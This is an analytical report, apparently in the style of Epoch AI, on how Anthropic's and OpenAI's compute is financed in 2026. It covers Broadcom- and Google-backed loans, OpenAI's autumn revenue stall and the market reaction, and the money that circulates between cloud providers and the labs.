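At Lake Mariner, investors lent $3.2 billion at 7.75% to project companies sponsored by TeraWulf, the developer. Fluidstack, the tenant, pays no rent during construction, and the lenders depend on TeraWulf's commitment to fund finishing the buildings. As TeraWulf delivers each building, Fluidstack starts paying rent under a ten-year lease, which it can extend twice, by five years each time. Google's backstop takes effect only when the lease for that building begins. If Fluidstack then defaults, Google can either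 pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return for the backstop, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

The Lake Mariner lenders charge two percentage points more than the A2 chip lenders, despite Google's backstop. Epoch attributes this to possible construction delays and to the backstop's conditions and limits. It could not estimate how much the backstop saved, because Lake Mariner has no comparable tranche without it. Fluidstack's initial ten-year lease is twice as long as Anthropic's chip lease, so the buildings will probably need a second generation of chips, and someone willing to pay for them, before the ten years are over.

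### What the lenders were betting on

These loans fund data centres and chips to meet expected enterprise demand, years before customers pay for the tokens, so lenders' beliefs about Anthropic's sales in 2030 matter as well as its sales today.

Epoch considers the case a good test of whether investors will lend against future growth, because they arranged much of the financing in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue spiked. The chip loan, which makes up about 70% of the debt, is a weaker test. Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom announced it in June 2026, when Anthropic's run-rate revenue had already passed $47 billion. According to a person 张 cites, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was still wary in March of using the company's balance sheet for such guarantees.

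The $15.2 billion for data centres, which Google backed, is therefore most of the evidence that Anthropic could borrow before the revenue came. The chip loan shows that lenders were willing to make a five-year loan after a few months of exceptional sales.

### Whether lenders will keep lending

Epoch concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Lending since then gives that conclusion some support. Nine days after Epoch published, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reported talks on a second, larger chip loan. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion Financing* (2026) announced the loan on 26 October. A new vehicle will use the $63 billion to buy chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027.

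Broadcom again backs only the senior debt, about $43.5 billion, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report. About $19.5 billion, or 31% of the loan, has no such backing, compared with 13% in June. Investors agreed to take more than four times as much direct exposure to Anthropic as they had less than five months earlier.

Lenders may have charged more for the newer debt. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026) relayed a post on X that put the yield offered to Blackstone above 10%, compared with 8.5% on the B notes in June. The post is weak evidence, but a higher yield would make sense if investors had to take on much more of Anthropic's risk. The extra cost would not stop the build-out, because even at 10%, interest on $19.5 billion is about $2 billion a year, or 3% of Anthropic's annualized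 third-quarter revenue. A shortage of willing lenders would be a bigger problem.

Most of the money still depends on Broadcom's promises. Its backstops for the two chip loans could reach about $72 billion if both loans were outstanding in full, although the first backstop will shrink as Anthropic pays rent. In May 2026 Broadcom had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion in cash. The ratings agency S&P judged the June backstop mildly negative for Broadcom's credit. Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would rise if it did several such deals in a short period.

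Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for frontier labs, including OpenAI, through 2028. 张 reported that this could require up to $700 billion of chip purchases. If Broadcom backed 69% of that, the same share as in October, it would have to guarantee about $480 billion. The arrangement is unlikely to grow that far on Broadcom's credit alone, so lenders would have to find other guarantors or accept much more direct exposure to the labs.

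Broadcom's promise would also be weakest if Anthropic stopped paying, which is when lenders would need it. Anthropic will probably be Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, another Reuters report, so Broadcom would lose that customer and owe money to its lenders at the same time. A general fall in demand for AI would also lower the resale price of the racks. Nobody has yet had to sell a gigawatt of used TPUs, so any estimate of their price in such a sale is a guess.

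Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through convertible notes, or to find a partner that will. That could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic owes on a separate five-year TPU lease. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that certain defaults could make much of its rent due immediately and restrict its use of this loan. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing looked like "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies' revenue.

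Seven of Anthropic's suppliers, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom, also bought $26 billion of its shares alongside the November flotation, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Some of the cash that reassures Anthropic's lenders therefore comes from companies that sell to it.

Credit ratings affect who can lend to Anthropic directly. In June the agency KBRA rated Anthropic BB+, the highest speculative-grade (junk) rating and one step below investment grade, the category for safer borrowers. EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing Push* (2026) relayed that KBRA had no figures for free cash flow and used a risk score instead of a full financial model.

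The three largest rating agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, had not rated Anthropic by late October. Bankers for Anthropic and OpenAI had been pressing for quick investment-grade ratings, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026). Blackstone, a lender in both chip deals, had expected Anthropic to get an investment-grade rating, but then told its investors that the company might be rated junk after its flotation, according to *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that by 23 November bond investors generally expected a junk rating, because they doubted that Anthropic would generate enough cash to meet its commitments, which had reached $900.9 billion.

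Anthropic's current debts are small, so its credit ratings will mostly depend on its future obligations. 董 (2026) reported in *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”* that its leases that had not yet started rose from about $50 billion to $321 billion in the first half of 2026. Tony Trzcinka, a bond manager at Impax Asset Management, said the balance sheet would support an investment-grade rating at today's level of debt, but he thought the agencies would also weigh the payment schedule, the company's short history and its circular dealings with suppliers.

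A junk rating would shut Anthropic out of much of the cheap lending from insurers and pension funds, but the company could still borrow. The banks announced the $63 billion loan about ten days after the press revealed KBRA's rating.

**Other developers' loans.** Meta used a similar vehicle to raise $27.3 billion for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, but it provided the support itself, and investors priced the bonds much like Meta's own. SpaceX got investment-grade ratings from all three large agencies and sold $25 billion of bonds in June 2026, though their price fell soon afterwards. Both companies can borrow against large businesses outside AI, while Anthropic depends on its suppliers' credit. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone have so far not announced a loan for OpenAI through their platform, so Anthropic remains the main test of whether this kind of financing works for an independent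 lab.

That test has covered only a few months of rent, all paid while revenue was rising, because Anthropic's racks began to arrive in mid-2026. Epoch expects later loans to become larger and cheaper if the first ones perform well and the labs keep growing. Since August the loans have become larger but probably not cheaper. A harder test would come if Anthropic's sales stalled in 2027, when chips from both loans will be arriving and the rent on them will be rising.

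## OpenAI: compute bought ahead of sales, and the revenue stall of autumn 2026

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 and expects about $35 billion of revenue, or 70 cents for each dollar of compute. Anthropic had almost the same ratio in the last quarter of 2025, just before its sales took off, and OpenAI is counting on a similar jump. It forecasts that revenue will triple to about $105 billion in 2027, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). But OpenAI's sales stopped growing in October and November 2026.

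### Costs and capacity before the stall

OpenAI is a private company, so most figures for 2026 come from journalists' unnamed sources. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are more reliable because Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, took them from audited accounts, which the *Financial Times* also verified.

| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
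|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

OpenAI made a gross profit of $5.6 billion in 2025, a margin of 43%, after paying the cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of serving customers. That was less than the $7.3 billion it spent on sales, marketing and administration, so customers paid for none of its research if those costs are deducted first, or 29% of it if research is deducted first. Investors covered the rest, as they did at Anthropic that year.

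OpenAI's net loss of $38.5 billion also reflects a $41.6 billion change in the estimated value of convertible interests and warrants, an accounting charge like the one on Anthropic's notes. Its cash burn (cash spending minus cash income) was only about $8 billion, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Pay in shares and unpaid bills probably explain part of the gap between that figure and the operating loss. At the end of 2025, OpenAI owed Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, $3.6 billion.

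Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025, including $10.6 billion for research and development, which Zitron thinks was mostly the cost of training models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) noted that the total is close to the $16 billion of cloud spending that the press had reported.

The data centres that OpenAI rents had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the 2025 figure equals about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 10% to 15% of the AI compute then running worldwide. Because newer chips do more computing per watt, OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its capacity in 2025, more than quadrupling from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s. Revenue grew more slowly, by 3.5-fold, and compute already cost more than OpenAI's entire revenue. In 2026 OpenAI plans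 to triple its compute spending and expects revenue to grow about 2.7-fold.

OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. Some outside forecasters expect it to have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, so reaching 12 would mean doubling again within a year.

Its longer-term plans have grown too. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and presented this as a more moderate plan. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Part of the increase may come from including infrastructure in the total. OpenAI expects annual revenue to rise from about $36 billion to $350 billion over the same period.

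### Who pays OpenAI

OpenAI depends less on businesses than Anthropic does, although the difference is shrinking. By the autumn, business and consumer customers each brought in about half of its revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Brockman put the business share at more than half. Business sales doubled in the third quarter, so if the even split is right, business customers were paying about $25 billion a year at the end of September, up from about $12.5 billion three months earlier.

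More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. At $20 a month each, they would bring in $24 billion a year, close to the consumer half of OpenAI's revenue. Subscribers who use ChatGPT more cost more to serve but do not pay more unless they upgrade, so OpenAI has looked for other income from its users. It began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. The advertising run-rate was $1 billion in August (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*) and reached $3 billion in early December. The December figure is inflated because OpenAI based it on sales on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year, but it is still only about 6% of the company's total.

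### From GPT-6 to the stall

OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, and Anthropic overtook it on quarterly revenue for the first time, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). In the third quarter, revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report, credited new models, price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents. The strongest of the new models, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September, and OpenAI ended that month with a run-rate of about $50 billion.

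Even in this quarter, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Pay in shares added another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), so the full operating loss was about $13.5 billion. Anthropic lost $567 million in the same quarter.

OpenAI expected its run-rate to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site 虎嗅网. In early December the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the run-rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the internal forecast. The two reports are consistent, because steady growth from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would have put the run-rate at about $63 billion by the end of November. Landymore had written in November that OpenAI was already $20 billion short of what it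 had told investors, but he seems to have read the year-end target as a figure for September.

People who spoke to the *Journal* blamed the stall largely on GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on 17 November. Some early testers criticised it harshly, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company needed to make its models easier to use. But the run-rate had not grown since the end of September, so GPT-6.2 can explain only the last two weeks of the stall. Competition better explains October. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 only 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, and Google returned to the frontier on 13 October with Gemini 4 Argon.

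The September figure may also have been too high to begin with. OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a year's usage projected from recent data, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. A burst of heavy use after a launch would raise that projection above what customers go on to pay. OpenAI declined to tell *Fortune* how it does the calculation.

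The stall makes little difference to revenue in 2026, because OpenAI forecast almost $13 billion for the fourth quarter and a flat run-rate of $50 billion would bring in $12.5 billion. It matters much more for 2027. To book $105 billion that year, OpenAI would need its run-rate to more than triple, climbing steadily from $50 billion in January to $160 billion in December. If it had started the year at $70 billion, the run-rate would only have needed to double, to $140 billion.

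OpenAI replied that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly", that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity, and that its enterprise run-rate had doubled in the third quarter, according to Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026). The doubling came before the stall, so it does not contradict the *Journal*'s report. Advertising could help more in time, but an extra $1 billion or $2 billion is too small to show in a total of "roughly $50 billion".

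### The market on 4 December

AI shares fell sharply on the day the news spread. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12.23% and Oracle fell 9.44%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026). Nvidia fell 7.81%, and the Nasdaq index fell 2.37%. Oracle's share price was at its lowest in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

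OpenAI was only one cause of the fall in AI shares. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) led with a report that Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late, and senators had questioned Nvidia's chief executive the day before about chips that may have reached China illegally. Weak employment figures came out the same morning, but they are unlikely to explain the fall, because most other American shares rose, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026).

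Oracle's fall is better evidence about OpenAI than Nvidia's is. Oracle has a contract worth about $300 billion to supply OpenAI with compute and has borrowed heavily to fulfil it, so its lenders and shareholders have good reason to worry about OpenAI's sales. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default hit a record on the same day, according to a Reuters report that 虎嗅网 cites. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat, perhaps because investors' hopes that it would gain from OpenAI's trouble offset their worries about AI in general.

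### What has changed at OpenAI

OpenAI had revised several of its financial plans by early December, but most of the changes began before the stall became public.

| Plan or forecast | Earlier version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Cash burn in 2026 | $25 billion (February) | $45 billion (December) |
| Revenue in 2026 | about $30 billion | $35 billion (December) |
| Private funding round | $30 billion (September) | $20 billion (by December) |
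| Valuation sought in that round | at least $1.4 trillion (September) | $1.25 trillion (by November) |
| Stock-market flotation | preparing to file (June) | 2027 (November) |

**Spending.** The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported on 1 December that spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. OpenAI expects to burn $20 billion more cash than it forecast in February, even though revenue is about $5 billion higher, so its spending will be about $25 billion over plan. Besides compute, it is paying to develop its own AI chip, Jalapeño, and a consumer device. It burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves an average of nearly $14 billion for each of the other three. OpenAI had not made large cuts to its overall spending by early December, but it had probably committed much of that money before sales stopped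 growing.

**Compute contracts.** Neither Forlini nor 虎嗅网 reports that the stall has led OpenAI to cut, delay or renegotiate a compute contract. This is only weak evidence that it has not, because companies usually negotiate such changes in private and the stall was only two months old. OpenAI may also have changed contracts earlier in the year for other reasons.

The stall could slow OpenAI's compute growth even if OpenAI doesn't decide to cut back. Its forecast of cash burn for 2026 to 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July while its compute plan grew. Stan explains that this was possible because partners are financing much of the construction. The growth therefore depends on those partners continuing to borrow. Nvidia, for example, has guaranteed up to $105 billion of credit for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI is leasing, much as Broadcom has for Anthropic's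 chips. On 25 November S&P put Nvidia's credit rating under review for a possible downgrade. In August Nvidia and six financial firms announced a $500 billion plan to finance AI infrastructure, but they had not invested any of it by 19 November. Oracle, however, says it already has all the money it needs for its OpenAI contract.

OpenAI cut its funding round because investors did not want to buy enough shares at the original price. It had raised about $11 billion by 6 November and has since given investors more time. Weak sales in October may have contributed, but the round was already in trouble before the *Journal* published its story. Anthropic's flotation gave investors another place to put their money and let them compare OpenAI's accounts with a rival's. One investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that their valuations did not deserve to be within 20% of each other.

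In June OpenAI was preparing to file confidentially for a flotation at a target valuation of $1 trillion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It had postponed the listing to 2027 by 10 November, so news of the stall cannot have caused the delay. The stall could affect the price, since two investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI may have to list below $1.25 trillion unless opinion on AI improves quickly.

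**Research and training.** The little evidence available suggests that OpenAI protected its research, at least at first. In October its median researcher used $2,400 of AI agents a day, 62% more than in September. That figure is at list prices, which exceed what the compute costs OpenAI. In the four weeks to 18 October, researchers who ran experiments each ran 68% more of them than the previous year's baseline. These figures, which 虎嗅网 took from an OpenAI research report, stop too early to show any response to the stall.

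In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest model for safety research. It said on 30 November that the pause had hurt its competitive position. OpenAI had plenty of money and growing sales at the time, so a training delay is not always a sign of financial trouble.

OpenAI's clearest reaction so far has been to change how it sells. Brockman told staff in a memo that, until the flotation, "time-discounted revenue" would replace the number of users as the company's most important measure. The new measure favours work that brings in money soon. OpenAI also widened its partnerships with Amazon and the business-software company Salesforce in early December, and reversed a decision to stop supplying the coding tool Cursor, which now belongs to Elon Musk's group and competes with OpenAI's own coding agent. Putting quick revenue first could move staff and compute away from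 long-term research, but no one has yet reported this happening.

It is too early to tell whether the stall will reduce OpenAI's research budget, but the company has enough cash to wait for a while. It had more than $100 billion at the end of September, according to 杨, and someone familiar with its finances told *Fortune* that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If revenue stayed at $50 billion in 2027 instead of rising to $105 billion, and OpenAI could not cut any costs, it would burn about $95 billion in cash instead of the planned $40 billion. It would burn about $63 billion if it kept its 2025 gross margin and could avoid the cost of serving the missing customers. Without new investment, the cash would then last between one and two years, so OpenAI would have to raise more money or reduce its plans well before 2029.

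### Demand that moved and demand that disappeared

OpenAI's stall would reduce the money available for frontier training across the industry only if customers cut their AI spending instead of moving it to other labs. If a company switches from an OpenAI model to Claude, Anthropic gets the revenue and can spend it on its own research.

Most of OpenAI's missing growth in October probably went to rivals. Anthropic's run-rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion that month, while OpenAI's shortfall against its forecast was about $13 billion by the end of November. If OpenAI's run-rate was flat throughout, their combined run-rate still grew by about 8% in October. In the third quarter, by contrast, Anthropic's growth had slowed while OpenAI's recovered, which Mowshowitz attributed partly to the strength of Astra. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy many labs' models, GPT-6.2 Astra's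 share of spending was a quarter of what GPT-6 Astra's had been at the same point after release. Developers there can switch models very easily, so these shares probably exaggerate how quickly large companies switch.

None of this shows any individual customer moving money from one lab to the other. Anthropic's existing customers had been increasing their spending rapidly for a year and might have done so in October anyway. OpenAI's revenue did not fall, so its customers may have kept paying it the same amount and put only their new spending elsewhere. Consumers also spent less than OpenAI had expected, and there is little reason to think they spent the difference on Anthropic's products, since Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses.

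Price cuts blur the distinction further. Claude Opus 5.5 does most tasks nearly as well as Anthropic's more expensive Fable 5.1, and Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. If a business that spent $100 on GPT-6 Astra moved the same number of tokens to Argon, it would pay Google $20. The labs' combined revenue would fall by $80 even though the business used as much AI as before. Revenue would fully recover only if the lower price led the business to use five times as many tokens.

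## Microsoft, Amazon and Google as sellers, suppliers and part-owners of the labs

A business that switches from an OpenAI model to Claude may still pay the same cloud provider. Amazon sells both through Bedrock, its cloud service for running models from many developers, and Microsoft also sells both. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent chips to the labs and own shares in them, so a customer's money can pass back and forth between a lab and its cloud provider.

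### Where $100 goes

When a company buys Claude through Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and, as Futurum Group explained, records Amazon's cut as a sales and marketing cost. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances said that subtracting the providers' cuts would lower its revenue by 6% to 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). That range is an average across all sales, including direct ones, so the cut on cloud sales must be larger. It would be 12% to 20% if half of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud providers, and 18% to 30% if a third did.

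The table assumes a cut of 20%. The Microsoft rows use the revenue shares that Epoch AI reported.

| $100 spent on | Provider keeps | Lab receives | Lab books as revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, directly from Anthropic | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Claude, through a cloud provider | $20 (assumed) | $80 | $100 |
| An OpenAI model from Microsoft, before April 2026 | $80 | $20 | $20 |
| An OpenAI model from Microsoft, since April 2026 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

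Differences in how the two companies book revenue account for little of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. In September 2026, Axios compared annualized revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic with $40 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic would still have led by $19 billion to $21 billion if it had excluded the providers' cuts.

Anthropic then has to pay for compute. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent 58 cents on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, or about $58 for $100 of sales. If R&D took 60% to 73% of that, as the estimates for Anthropic suggest, research accounted for $35 to $42. With Amazon's assumed $20 included, companies that sell compute would receive about $78 of the customer's $100. Amazon would get only part of that, because Anthropic also rents from Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others.

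These averages are only a rough guide to any single sale. Cloud providers run some of the labs' models on their own chips, and Epoch AI counts that compute separately from the labs' own, so Amazon's $20 may already cover the cost of answering the customer's requests. Anthropic also commits to most of its compute in advance, so an extra $100 of sales mostly helps it pay for chips it has already ordered rather than adding $58 to its bill.

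### What each provider sells, supplies and owns

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, added up the minimum payments in Anthropic's amended S-1. Anthropic owes the three cloud providers at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Microsoft's share rose to $44.9 billion from $31 billion in the September draft.

OpenAI's commitments are harder to check because the company has no public filing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists a $250 billion commitment that OpenAI made to Microsoft's Azure cloud in October 2025. It also lists $248 billion of contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic together have with Amazon. Subtracting Anthropic's part leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI.

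| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models it sells | Claude, OpenAI's models, open-weight models | Claude and its own Gemini | OpenAI's models and Claude |
| Anthropic's minimum payments, $ billion | 110.0 | 121.3 | 44.9 |
| OpenAI's commitment, $ billion | about 138 | not disclosed | 250 |
| Investment in Anthropic, $ billion | 18 so far, up to 15 more | 30 on offer, besides earlier investments | up to 5 |

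**Sales.** AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sold $46.0 billion of services in the third quarter of 2026, 39% more than a year earlier, and made an operating profit of $17.8 billion. Amazon (2026) also said that Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year before, but did not give Bedrock's sales in dollars. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years and thinks most businesses will use several of them, according to a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (鲍, 2026). Amazon would earn money on all the models it carries, whichever lab was ahead.

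A provider's backlog is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the provider has not yet booked. AWS's backlog was $578 billion on 30 September 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts would make up about 43% of that backlog if all of them were included. OpenAI accounts for 85% of the roughly $295 billion that the two labs have committed to Microsoft. Google includes Anthropic's commitment in a cloud backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars but does not name the company, as Cape Fear Advisors noted.

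The providers are not guaranteed all of their contracted revenue. Anthropic can end any of the three contracts if the supplier fails to fix a serious breach, and it can end parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft fails to deliver certain capacity. According to AIStockWire, most of OpenAI's contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms.

**Shareholdings.** Amazon had put $18.0 billion of cash into Anthropic by mid-2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which relies on Amazon's quarterly filings. Fortune (2026) reported that in April Amazon valued its holding at about $74 billion, based on the price investors paid in Anthropic's February round. In May Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of $965 billion. Accounting rules require owners of unlisted shares to revalue them when similar shares sell at a new price, so Amazon wrote up its preferred shares by about $50.5 billion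 in the second quarter, which is more than AWS's sales in the following quarter.

The write-up gave Amazon no cash to spend on data centres, but it distorted the company's profits. S&P Global (2026) treated operating income as the cleaner measure of that quarter. In the third quarter, Amazon's operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion, but its net income fell slightly because the same quarter of 2025 had included $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic.

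Microsoft said it held roughly 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, before OpenAI's 2026 funding rounds. Its investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic came with a promise from Anthropic to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity.

The stakes give the providers little formal control over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as mainly "strategic business partners". Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon has agreed to hold no more than 12% of the company.

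Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available as Amazon delivers compute, while Google can make its remaining $30 billion depend on Anthropic reaching revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts. Under Google's condition, if Anthropic's sales fell far enough, it could lose revenue and part of its funding at once.

### When money goes round in a loop

Critics call these arrangements circular financing. Suppose a provider invests $5 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it renting the provider's data centres. The provider reports an extra $5 billion of cloud sales, although it has only got its own money back. At AWS's operating margin of 39%, the compute would cost about $3.1 billion to supply, so the provider has in effect paid $3.1 billion for $5 billion of shares. Anyone who judges the provider by its cloud growth would be counting sales funded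 by its own money, and might lend it more to build data centres.

The defence is that outside customers now pay most of the bill. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was well above its compute bill and its operations generated cash, so it did not need its suppliers' investments to pay them. The investments in the table above total about $68 billion, only a quarter of what Anthropic must pay the three providers. Google's earlier investments would raise that share somewhat, but customers or other investors would still have to provide most of the money.

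The charge was stronger in the first half of 2025, when Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Investors, including Amazon and Google, had to cover at least half of the bill.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts partly support both sides. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and about half of its total costs. Much of this money could have come from OpenAI's other investors, and funding from an investor that sells the lab no compute is not circular. Only about 9% of OpenAI's revenue came from two of its own investors, $867 million from SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft, so most of the demand for its products was real. But customers did not pay OpenAI enough to cover its bill from Microsoft.

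Money could also circulate between the labs and their customers. If one of Anthropic's suppliers were among the five customers that bring in about a quarter of its revenue, some of the money Anthropic paid for compute would return as sales. An outsider would have trouble tracing such payments. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 relationships between them, only four of which both sides had named. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, which named Anthropic in its filings, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai.

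Backlogs inflate apparent demand more than this year's sales do. AIStockWire counted $1.57 trillion of signed compute contracts in November 2026, about $1.4 trillion of it from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is nearly eleven years of the two labs' combined revenue at the autumn's pace of about $131 billion a year. The total includes the upper limits of some contracts, so it overstates what the labs must pay. Even so, most of the backlog depends on sales the labs have not yet made, and a provider that builds to meet it is relying on the same growth forecasts as the labs' investors.

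### Spending more than the business brings in

A provider receives the contracted money only as it hands over capacity, as Sean points out, so it has to build first. Epoch AI fitted trends to the quarterly filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year, while operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, was growing about 23%. In June 2026 Epoch projected that the five companies' combined capital expenditure would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter.

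Oracle was already spending more than it generated, and Amazon was about to. If trends continued, Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028.

Amazon's free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, has turned negative. It was $14.8 billion in the year to September 2025. By the year to March 2026 it had fallen to $1.2 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). In the year to September 2026 it was negative $42.4 billion, on operating cash flow of $168.3 billion. Capital expenditure in the third quarter alone was $75.9 billion.

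Alphabet also burned through more cash in the third quarter, and its purchases of property and equipment passed $51 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). If its spending now exceeds its operating cash flow, it crossed that line about two quarters earlier than Epoch's trend implied. These results fit the projection, but they do not show whether the five companies crossed together, because Microsoft had the most room left. One quarter is also weak evidence because Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter, and Epoch found that adjusting for seasonality delayed the crossing by about three months.

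The companies have filled the gap mainly by borrowing. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that the five largest builders issued $136 billion of debt in 2025, which paid for about a third of their capital expenditure, and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026. They have also spent less on share buybacks. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling new shares, according to The Decoder, and FactSet (2026) noted a growing use of large leases. Amazon's filing (2026) shows that it raised a net $52.8 billion from lenders and other financing in the first quarter, which left it with $104.7 billion of cash.

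All five companies were still profitable in mid-2026, when Epoch published its analysis. But a company pays for a data centre up front and spreads the cost over many years in its accounts, so it can run short of cash while reporting large profits. Cash will probably get tighter. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, and expects a significant increase in 2027. According to Reuters figures relayed by The Next Web, the five companies' capital expenditure will rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, while their operating cash flow will rise by only about $340 billion.

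The labs therefore depend on outside capital both for their own budgets and for the data centers their cloud providers build. Investors who lost confidence in AI could charge Amazon or Oracle more to borrow, which could slow the growth of frontier compute even if the labs' customers kept paying.

### What an ordinary cloud customer pays for

A company that rents only storage and databases from Amazon still contributes a little to frontier training. AWS earns about $39 of operating profit on $100 of sales. In the spring of 2026, Amazon invested $10 billion in Anthropic, equal to about 6% of its operating cash flow for the year to September. If Amazon invested the same share of the $39, a little over $2 would go to Anthropic. Amazon also agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. Including that first payment, about $6 of the $39 would go to the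 two labs. If the same customer spent the $100 on Claude, Anthropic would receive about $80.
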